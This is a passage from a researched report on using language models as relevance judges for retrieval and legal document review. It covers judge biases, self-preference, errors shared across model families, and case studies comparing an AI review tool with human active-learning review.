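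Teams therefore shuffle the list a few times and combine the results. In k-sampling, which Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline for ITEM, the model judges the original list and k shuffled versions, and a majority vote decides the result. Shuffling prevents the same passages from always having the worst places, but voting removes the remaining noise slowly. In Xie and Alanwar's test, a majority vote over nine orders of each batch cost nine times as much and still left 52% to 60% of the changes in judgments between one set of batches and another. Unless the passages depend on one another, judging each one separately is usually a better use of the money.

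### Length and wording

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) found that models often overrate irrelevant passages that contain words from the question. Yu and colleagues later found the same in their four models, though to very different degrees.

The opposite error is more dangerous for recall. Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the model had rated irrelevant, and added an opening sentence that answered the question without using any of the question's main words. Most models then gave the passages a 1 or a 2. A 2 is reasonable, given how strict UMBRELA's top grade is, but a 1 means the judge missed the answer. This error could exclude a firm's key passage that reports a "greenhouse gas inventory" and never mentions "CO2 emissions".

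To test length and style, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages and kept only the versions that Gemini classed as having the same meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference to the grades. All four models tended to grade summaries lower than the originals. Lengthening passages raised the grades of many that had scored low but lowered the grades of some that had scored high.

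Bias may not fully explain the result for summaries. A summary can keep the general meaning but drop the detail that made the passage useful, and no person checked the rewrites. Chance may also have contributed to the result for longer versions, because the researchers chose passages by the grade the model first gave them. Some of those grades happened to be too low or too high, and they would tend to move back towards the middle after any rewrite.

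Tests on chatbot answers suggest that newer models rarely choose an answer just because it is longer. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and in all of them the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011. But this test compared two answers side by side, so it doesn't show whether a judge grades a short passage fairly on its own. A bias against short passages would make a judge more likely to miss a footnote with one corrected figure. A team can check for this bias by comparing the judge's recall on short and long useful passages.

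### Documents that are no longer in force

Sometimes a passage lacks the information needed to judge it. For example, a later agreement may have replaced a contract clause that otherwise answers a lawyer's question, and a model given only the clause cannot detect this.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice such replacements when they have the information. The judges checked short answers that cited a document, which is a different task from scoring passages but depends on the same knowledge. The documents were 48 internet standards that a newer standard had replaced, according to the official index. For each one, the researchers wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old standard as current. They also wrote three correct answers for comparison:

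- One cited the new standard.
- One cited the old standard for a date before its replacement existed.
- One cited a different old standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

The researchers gave the judges the titles, dates and summaries of both the older and the newer document. In some runs, they also included a line from an amendment record showing the status of the cited document. They counted an error as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that the newer document had replaced the older one.

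With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple program that checked the record would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, because real records often have gaps. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| What the judge saw besides the documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
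|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though the evidence of the replacement was still in the prompt. A second random choice of deletions gave the same result. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but judges still caught far fewer cases with it than without a record. In most missed cases, the judge approved the answer without raising any problem, so a reviewer would have had no reason to look further.

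Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete led three judges to catch most of the replacements they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms. With no record, the judges wrongly reported 6 to 9 of the 48 updated standards as replaced. The correct record cut this to zero for three judges and to 4 for Claude. With the warning, the number rose again to 8 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Gemini. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two. The warning is still worth including in high-stakes work because a missed replacement usually does more harm than a false alarm.

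The judges did well without a record partly because a new internet standard often repeats the title and summary of the old one. When the titles were nearly the same, the judges caught 29 to 33 of 33 errors. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. A contract amendment can look nothing like the original contract, so these models might do much worse on legal files. Shah and colleagues also tested seven judges on clauses from Indian solar regulations. Human reviewers disagreed with the answer key on 18 of 60 candidate cases, and the paper draws no conclusions from that test.

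A judge may also catch errors without comparing dates. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 errors but also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the old standard for an earlier date. A filter that rejected old standards in this way would be harmful in a lawsuit about events in 2019, where the clause that applied that year may be the most useful passage in the file. It is safer to attach each document's date and known amendments to its passages and let the reader decide which version applies.

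### The credibility of the source

A passage's text may also reveal little about whether its source deserves trust. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether five open models could rate the authority of websites, using PageRank, a score based on links from other important sites, as the reference. When Qwen3-32B was given only the site's name and rated one site at a time, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with PageRank. Adding text from the site made almost no difference. But when the model rated a whole list at once, adding text lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63.

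The researchers then tested authority as a filter on 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages per question. A model scored the pages by relevance, usefulness or authority and answered from the three highest-scoring pages. When scoring authority, it saw only the web address. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
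|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

Filtering by authority worked best for every model, and filtering by relevance often made answers worse than using no filter. A page can address the question directly and still be wrong. But the test was unusually favorable to filtering by authority, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation and mixed pages from high- and low-ranking sites. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the unfiltered answers were hardly better than chance.

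Company files and court disclosures have no PageRank, and low authority is a poor reason to discard a document from them. An email from a junior engineer has less authority than the annual report it contradicts, but it may be more useful. UMBRELA's instruction to consider trustworthiness could push such an email below the threshold. A separate credibility score would let the reader see the doubt about the source without losing the passage.

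## Experiments on self-preference and errors shared between models

A judge's errors can also depend on which other models took part in the work. The best-known case is self-preference, in which a model picks its own answer over an equally good one from another model. People wrote most of the documents in a typical legal or financial archive, so this bias rarely applies to them directly. But a judge may favour human-written passages that a related model ranked highly during the search. It may also favour documents written with AI help. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) cites estimates that by late 2024 such help was detectable in up to 24% of corporate press releases and 18% of financial consumer complaints.

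### Bias towards model-based rankers

Balog and colleagues tested for both biases. They used 97 questions from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, for which NIST's assessors had graded web passages from 0 to 3. BM25 found 100 passages per question, and 13 rankers (programs that order search results) rearranged them. Seven of the rankers used language models, from a small T5 model to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other six were controls that the researchers built from the human grades. One sorted the passages perfectly by grade, and the rest contained deliberate errors, such as swapping the best passage with the worst.

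Four Gemini models then graded the passages with UMBRELA's prompt. The smallest model agreed with people no better than chance. The table shows nDCG scores for the first ten passages on the 2019 questions, calculated once from the human grades and once from the grades given by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest judge.

| Ranker | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
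| Control: best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Control: best two and worst two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | +0.070 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |

The perfect control finished far ahead of all seven model-based rankers when humans graded the passages, but behind all of them when Gemini did. Across all 14 systems, including BM25, the tau between the human-graded and Gemini-graded rankings was only 0.08 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020.

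Balog and colleagues conclude that the judges have a strong bias towards model-based rankers. The size of that bias is uncertain, because the researchers built the controls from the same human grades they used to score them. A second person who disagreed with some of those grades would also have given the perfect control a lower score. When Gemini's grades replaced the human ones, BM25, which contains no language model, gained about as many points as the model-based rankers, although it had more room to improve. The change closed 42% of the gap between BM25's score and a perfect 1, compared with 64% to 79% for the model-based rankers. The rankers and judges clearly shared a standard of relevance that differed from the assessors'. The test can't show whether judges favour closely related models over other models, since Google developed all the language models in it.

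The judges also had trouble telling close systems apart. With the human grades, the difference between any two of the six controls was statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro put 3 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order in 2019 and 1 in 2020. In both years, it also found a significant difference between two model-based rankers where the human grades showed none. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) likewise reports that model labels rank the top systems unfairly and produce many false positives in significance tests.

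Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested the extreme case, in which the same model ranks and judges. They used each of eight rankers, from three model families, to judge all eight. Each judge tended to give its own ranking the highest score and its family's rankings the next highest. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA gave its own ranking the highest score and the 13-billion version's the second highest, and the 13-billion version did the reverse.

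Part of this result is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model ranks ten passages by score, and the same model then judges them, accepting every passage that scores above 0.5. All the accepted passages must come first, so the ranking looks perfect even if none of the passages is relevant.

The judges favored some model families over others, and arithmetic doesn't explain these preferences. The RankLLaMA judges and judges from an older family, monoT5, tended to rate each other's rankings second-best. They rated rankings from the third family, Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, much lower and sometimes close to BM25's. Rank1 also scored below the other two families on human labels, but well above BM25.

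### Passages written with AI help

Balog and colleagues tested whether a language model judge is biased for or against AI-written text. They drew 4,000 question–passage pairs, with equal numbers at each human-assigned grade. The passages came from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades than the originals, so the test found no bias in favor of text from the judge's own model family.

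Balog and colleagues also substituted the rewritten passages into the perfect control's rankings. Its score fell from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 questions and rose from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 ones, but neither change was statistically significant. These results cover one rewriting model and one judge, both now old. The researchers didn't have people check the rewrites, relying instead on an earlier study's finding that such rewriting preserves relevance.

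Other studies have found a preference for AI-written text, but many of them tested search models instead of judges. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that training a search model on relevance labels can create the preference. In one test, three search models trained this way ranked human-written and AI-written passages from nine collections, giving 27 results. Of these, 22 favoured the AI-written passages, 11 of them significantly, and four significantly favoured the human-written ones. The paper attributes the bias mainly to stylistic patterns in the training data.

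The difference in design may explain why the results conflict. A search model gives each passage a fine-grained score, so even a slight preference for one style can change the ranking. Balog and colleagues' judge had only four grades, so a slight preference would rarely change a passage's grade. Length may also matter. Making the model-written passages longer weakened the search models' preference but did not remove it, and Yu and colleagues found that judges react to length even when the meaning stays the same.

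In an archive that mixes human and AI-written documents, the bias may therefore do more harm in the search than in the judging. The search could leave out an engineer's roughly written note before the judge reads it. A team can check for this by comparing the search's recall on useful human-written passages with its recall on useful AI-written ones.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A model that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in 20 models. Each model answered 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

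The experiment measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one from another model in both presentation orders. The baseline was how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when the pair came from two other models. The difference between the two rates is the measure of self-preference.

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference, in percentage points |
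|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed by 20 points. None of the models tested is among the strongest models of December 2026.

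A biased judge can still show a difference near zero. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its position bias would have hidden any preference. The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equally good. When Yang and colleagues had people group 1,000 answers by quality, the groupings matched the automatic pairing in 79.8% of cases, although they had deliberately chosen hard cases.

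Hiding the author's name doesn't eliminate self-preference, because leading models can recognise their own unlabelled answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, by Mahbub and Feng, reports that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but paraphrasing the whole text could reverse that reduction. Yang and colleagues instead had judges compare each pair of answers on five qualities, including accuracy and depth, and then take a majority vote. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but a 70% reduction in one of them, LongCat, accounts for more than half of that average.

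These results have little bearing on how a judge grades human-written passages, because the judge wrote none of them. They are more relevant when a model summarises each document and the judge grades the summaries, or when the judge chooses between draft answers. Even then, the test forced a choice between texts of nearly equal quality, whereas a filter usually grades one text at a time. The direction of the bias also varied so much between models that no general correction would work. A team that needs to judge model-written text should test its own judge on such text.

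### When one family searches, judges and writes

Related models can do more damage when they handle every step of the analysis. Suppose a firm corrects its emissions figure in a footnote that refers only to "Scope 1 restatement". An embedding model might rank the footnote low, and a judge from the same family might grade it 1 for the same reason. The writing model then gives the old figure, and a fourth model from that family checks the answer against the kept passages and approves it. If all four models misread the footnote in the same way, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

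This is the circularity Soboroff warned about, extended to the whole pipeline, and it can badly distort a comparison of search systems. According to Balog and colleagues, the search run that Clarke and Dietz built to exploit an automatic judge ranked 5th under that judge's labels and 28th under human labels. Clarke and Dietz did this on purpose, but a team could get a similar result by accident if it kept adjusting its search until the judge's grades improved. The higher grades might reflect only a closer match between the search and the judge.

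Models from different companies can also be related. Perplexity's Decider (the newer version of pplx-decider) is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some training examples. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so a team often can't tell how independent two models are.

Labels from people who haven't seen the judge's grades can break the circle, provided the sample includes passages that the search ranked low.

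### Whether several judges are better than one

A common remedy for self-preference is to combine judges from several model families. *JudgeBlender* combines smaller open models to label passages, partly because a single judge can favour search systems built on similar models. Liu, Xu and colleagues also propose using a group of models in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*. Both methods depend on the judges making different mistakes.

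The evidence suggests that language models often make the same errors when they judge relevance. Fröbe and colleagues reported in 2025 that model assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that disagreements between models and NIST's assessors clustered around certain kinds of question, including requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguously worded questions. Averaging the grades of several models won't correct an error they all share, for example if they are all too strict on questions about policy.

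Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, directly measured how much judges' errors overlap. They compared two decision models, Jev and the Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Only the last three explain their verdicts in writing, so the two kinds of judge might make different errors. The test used essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that people had rated, but no retrieved passages.

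From each of seven datasets, the researchers took the 12 ratings where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human label. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 errors, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The rate expected by chance was 50.3%, estimated from how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. The models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

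Some of the judgments counted as errors may be reasonable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with one another. In Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues' *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a person who independently reviewed disputed cases agreed more closely with GPT-4o than with the original human assessor. A human label that several models contradict is therefore worth checking, but the models' agreement doesn't prove the label wrong, because they may all have made the same mistake.

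A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of the useful passages. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss a given passage is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

so a majority vote raises recall from 80% to 89.6%. Now suppose that all three judges miss the same 15% of useful passages, perhaps because the wording is unusual. To reach a total of 20%, each judge must also miss 5.9% of the rest, and these extra misses are independent. A majority then misses

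0.15 + 0.85 × (3 × 0.059² × 0.941 + 0.059³) = 0.158.

| Rule for keeping a passage | Recall with independent errors | Recall with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts it | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| At least two of three accept it | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| Any of three accepts it | 99.2% | 85.0% |

When judges share errors, even the most generous rule, which accepts a passage if any judge does, recovers only a quarter of the missed passages. If the archive holds 200 useful passages, the judges will still miss 30, no matter how many of this kind the team adds. The rule also gives the team more useless passages to read. If each judge wrongly accepts 5% of useless passages, and these errors are independent, the three together accept 14%.

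In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the best single judge. A panel can do worse than its best judge if weaker judges outvote it. On a set of learner essays, the Decider matched the human rating 47% of the time, while the three language models matched it 14%, 15% and 30% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which a decision model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that used the three cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Cascades that matched the best language model usually cost less than half as much, so cascading saves money but finds little more evidence.

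Disagreement between judges can still help a team decide which passages a person should read first. Agreement is less informative, and people should also read a random sample of the passages that every judge rejected.

### Checking one model against another

The same problem affects validation. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) presents two medical benchmarks for questions that nurse-midwives ask. Mamabench tests answers and includes 6,853 physician labels from an earlier dataset, which users can compare with their own judge's verdicts. Mamaretrieval tests the search for passages in maternal health guidelines. Qwen3.5-397B made all 230,964 of its relevance labels, and no clinician checked them at scale.

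Ren compared the Qwen judge with Claude Opus 4.7 on 62 question–passage pairs, scored from 0 to 6. The models agreed on whether the passage scored at least 3 for 59 pairs, and on whether it scored at least 5 for 53. With so few pairs, the true disagreement rate at the lower threshold could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Ren states that this checks the judge against another model, not against clinicians, and advises using the labels to compare search methods instead of assuming each label is correct.

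Agreement between the two models also can't reveal a flaw in the grading rules they share. The scale gives up to two points each for clinical content, specific guidance and the share of the passage that addresses the question. A long passage with an exact drug dose in one sentence could score 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and be discarded at a threshold of 5. Two models that applied the rules perfectly would both give it a 4, even though a midwife who needed the dose might call the passage essential.

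Related models were also used at other stages. A smaller Qwen model wrote each question from a guideline passage, so the questions may suit a Qwen judge better than a midwife's own hurried wording would. When that smaller model sorted questions by medical subject for mamabench, its labels matched the larger Qwen model's 98.1% of the time. On a set of Kenyan cases, its labels matched those from another source only 86.8% of the time. Ren attributes most of the disagreement on the Kenyan cases to deliberately stricter rules, and notes that the 98.1% figure measures consistency within a model family more than independent agreement.

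Midwives could validate the passage judge better by grading a random sample of passages without seeing the models' scores, plus extra passages from just below each threshold. They should also grade some passages that both models scored 0, because comparing the models would count any useful ones as correct rejections.

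## Case studies of complete reviews in litigation and research

Most of the experiments so far tested one part of a filter at a time. In a complete review, the search, the judge, its threshold and the people who check its output all affect which documents are kept, and an error at one stage can hide an error at another. Two case studies from 2026 followed complete reviews. One applied a litigation standard to a public archive of company documents, and the other screened abstracts for a literature review in psychology. In both, the judges decided whether whole documents or abstracts met written criteria, which is closer to judging relevance than usefulness.

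### Two reviews of one opioid archive

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those the other side has validly requested. In this comparison, a document about opioid sales counted as responsive only if it held evidence that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

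The first review used active learning, the established form of technology-assisted review (TAR). Software ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be responsive, and people read from the top and label each one. The software then learns from their labels and ranks the rest again. A team of 24 people labelled 34,409 documents this way, and the review selected only those they had labelled responsive.

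The second review used aiR for Review, a language model tool from the software company Relativity. A lawyer wrote a prompt that set out the standard, and the tool labelled every document and gave reasons with citations. *Beyond the Bar*, which reports an earlier test of GPT-4 in a live case, compares such a prompt to the protocol that senior lawyers write for human reviewers. The tool runs on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, but neither Keeling nor the study's critics name the version.

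To measure both reviews, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and marked 73 as responsive. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Human team with active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents selected | 120 | 224 |
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 47 | 64 |
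| Recall | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) |
| Precision | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| Human working time for the whole review | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The intervals for recall don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. But the intervals account only for sampling error, not for the chance that the expert was wrong.

In the sample, aiR found 17 more responsive documents than the team but also selected 87 more non-responsive ones, or about five for each additional responsive document. Its result is better if missing a responsive document is more than about five times as bad as handling a non-responsive one. In *Results Are In*, Keeling argues that selecting more documents to miss fewer responsive ones is worthwhile in many high-stakes matters.

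The precision of 28.6% would probably not hold for the whole archive of 1.4 million documents. The 45,004 documents were not selected at random, and 7.3% of them were responsive. If 1% of the full archive were responsive and aiR's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 5%.

### Who has the final say

Four months later, Cormack and Grossman (2026), two information scientists at the University of Waterloo, reanalysed the data and disputed the comparison in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. They objected that a document in the active-learning review had to pass both the software and a human reviewer, while in the aiR review the tool's label was final. They calculated each system's recall under both arrangements.

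| Who makes the final decision | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| The human team | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

The Redgrave study had compared the 64% with the 88%. Within each row, aiR has no advantage.

Neither row proves that the two technologies are equally good. When the team made the final decisions, it rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, which held recall to about 64% whichever software was used first. Recall after the team's review would have been mediocre even if the software had found every responsive document.

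The 97.2% figure has a different weakness. It counts all 34,409 documents that the active-learning software showed the team, which were 76% of the collection. Precision at that point would have been about 9%, compared with 28.6% for aiR. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using active learning this way would probably cost too much to be proportionate.

Their more useful comparison is with S-CAL, a form of active learning that needs a fixed number of human labels. They trained it on 2,000 of the team's labels and let it classify the remaining documents without human review. It roughly matched aiR's balance of recall and precision at both settings they tested, but the sample had only 73 responsive documents, so they could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

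S-CAL also needs little computing time. Software converted the documents into vectors in less than an hour, and training and classification then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. But S-CAL needs more human work than aiR did. At the team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 50 to 65 hours, compared with the 18 hours the lawyer spent on aiR. Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman what aiR costs beyond a subscription's allowance, so nobody can yet compare total costs.

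The original comparison is still useful to a firm choosing between these two workflows. As Redgrave ran them, the one with aiR found more of the expert's responsive documents. The result doesn't show that a language model beats older machine learning, because most of the difference came from removing the human reviewers. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, similarly accepts that the tool did better than one particular active-learning workflow, but rejects the comparison's headline that generative AI is "better than TAR".

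### What each side stands to gain

Keeling is co-managing partner of Redgrave, advises clients on document review and presented his results on the blog of Relativity, which sells aiR. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study by promising a 98% cut in review hours. The human reviewers worked under Redgrave's supervision and came from Cimplifi, a review company that also sells AI-assisted services. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant and notes that the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study.

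The critics also have an interest, since Cormack and Grossman developed both S-CAL and the version of active learning that they found superior to the one in the study. Redgrave gave them the data and explained its methods but kept its prompts confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the aiR review. Grossman, Cormack and Baron had argued in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024) that language models would remain unproven for this work until someone had tested reproducible procedures on benchmarks and validated them in each application. Redgrave does not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

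The two sides had disagreed before. In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling and three co-authors argued that review by human lawyers greatly improves what a party hands over. Grossman and Cormack replied that human screening of the software's selections raises precision but lowers recall. The 2026 data support their claim about recall. When Cormack and Grossman passed aiR's selections through the human team, recall fell from 88% to 59.5%.

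### Two usable cut-offs

aiR sorts documents into several categories, and the 88% figure depends on which categories count as responsive. To reach it, Redgrave had to include documents labelled "marginal" or "error" along with the clearly responsive ones. Cormack and Grossman call this the liberal reading. Their strict reading counts only documents labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive".

The study compared each reading with the expert's labels by overlap, which is the number of documents both selected divided by the number at least one selected. The human team and the expert both selected 47 of the sampled documents, and 146 were selected by at least one of them, so their overlap was 47/146, or 0.322.

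| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| aiR, liberal | 0.275 |
| Human team | 0.322 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 |
| aiR, strict | 0.421 |

On the strict reading, aiR agreed with the expert more closely than the human team did. The liberal reading has the lowest overlap in the table, but it found 88% of the responsive documents. Overlap penalizes needless selections and missed documents equally, so a team that picked its threshold by overlap would choose the strict reading and miss evidence that the liberal reading found.

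Cormack and Grossman object that aiR offers only these two cut points and no principled way to choose between them. Lawyers can choose by using a labelled sample to count how many responsive and non-responsive documents the two extra categories add, then comparing that ratio with the relative cost of a miss. The objection that there are only two cut points is harder to answer, because aiR had no setting that would give a recall of 95%, for example. With active learning, a reviewer can watch how often responsive documents turn up and stop when the rate falls below the threshold given by the cost rule.

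### An expert who changed his mind

An overlap of 0.322 between the team and the expert is low but ordinary for legal work. Cormack and Grossman collected figures from earlier studies in which professional reviewers labelled the same documents, and the overlaps ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. A state archivist who labelled documents twice agreed with himself more, with overlaps from 0.602 to 0.806 depending on the kind of record.

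In the Redgrave study, the expert whose decisions served as the standard later changed some of them. After finishing his blind review, he looked again at 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive, this time with access to the tool's reasons and citations. He changed ten decisions to responsive, and Cameron reports that he moved another six to "borderline".

Keeling presents the ten as documents that aiR helped a human expert to catch. If he is right, the sample contained at least 83 responsive documents, and the expert had found 88% of them. aiR's recall would then be 89% and its precision 33%. The human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found.

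Cameron's second explanation is that fluent reasons persuaded the expert of something untrue. People tend to check a polished answer less carefully, a habit known as automation bias. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations because no second expert ruled on the ten documents. Nobody showed the expert the tool's reasons for rejecting documents that he had accepted, so the exercise could only add responsive documents, not remove any.

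A third possibility is that some people change their minds on a second reading without any help. At the archivist's best overlap of 0.806, a person who marked 73 documents responsive each time would choose about eight different ones the second time. Record-keeping decisions are a different task, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is close enough to ten that the possibility matters.

A better experiment would divide the disputed documents at random into three groups. The expert would reread the first with the tool's reasons, the second with equally fluent reasons for the opposite answer, and the third with no reasons. If he changed his mind as often in the second group as in the first, the reasons would be persuading him whether or not they were true. A second expert, who had seen no reasons, could then decide which changes were right.

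Until someone runs such a test, a team should have its checkers record their own decision before they open the judge's explanation. Redgrave did this for the first reading, which made the effect visible. In a working review, the explanation usually sits beside the document, so there would be no blind decision for comparison.

### A check that reported 100% recall

The human team's own quality check produced a much higher recall estimate than the expert's sample. When active learning stops, lawyers commonly draw an elusion sample, a random selection of the documents that the software never sent to a reviewer. Any responsive documents in it count as misses. Redgrave's elusion sample contained none, which implied a recall of 100%, while the expert's sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%.

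Both numbers can be right, because a review can miss a responsive document in two ways. The software may never show it to anyone, or a reviewer may read it and label it wrongly. An elusion sample can detect only the first kind of miss. By Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software sent the team about 71 of the 73 responsive documents in the sample. The team then rejected about 24 of those, so reviewer error accounted for almost all of the missed documents.

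The team read and rejected roughly 645 of the sampled documents, and fewer than 4% of those were responsive. But rejected documents greatly outnumber responsive ones in a typical review, so even a small error rate among them can remove a third of the evidence. Each wrong label also becomes training data for the software, which can cause it to rank similar documents lower.

The remedy is to sample every group of documents, including those that people have already read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the consultant Douglas Forrest, illustrates this with a hypothetical review of five million documents.

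| Group | Documents | Share found responsive on checking | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responsive | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Labelled not responsive | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

A team that sampled only the unread documents would count all 250,000 positive labels as correct and estimate recall as 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Forrest's reviewers are implausibly careless, with an error rate on rejected documents about ten times the Redgrave team's. But real reviews have also shown large gaps between the two kinds of estimate. Forrest cites a 2024 study, whose authors include Grossman and Cormack, in which elusion-based estimates were in some cases 16 to 36 percentage points higher than those from a sample of all groups.

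A team that uses a language model as the first reader and people as the second can make the same mistake. If it samples only the passages the model rejected, it will miss useful passages that the model kept and a tired reviewer then rejected.

### What US courts require

Federal rules set no minimum recall. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to certify that the documents handed over are the result of a reasonable inquiry, and judges usually let the party holding the documents choose how to search them. By the start of 2026, no authority had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are responsive, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026).

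The first close test came on June 30, 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings and then have aiR make the final decision on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the tool's error rate, its elusion estimates and the number of human reviewers. As *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because the plaintiffs had not pointed to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over, and the size of the collection was not enough to justify the request.

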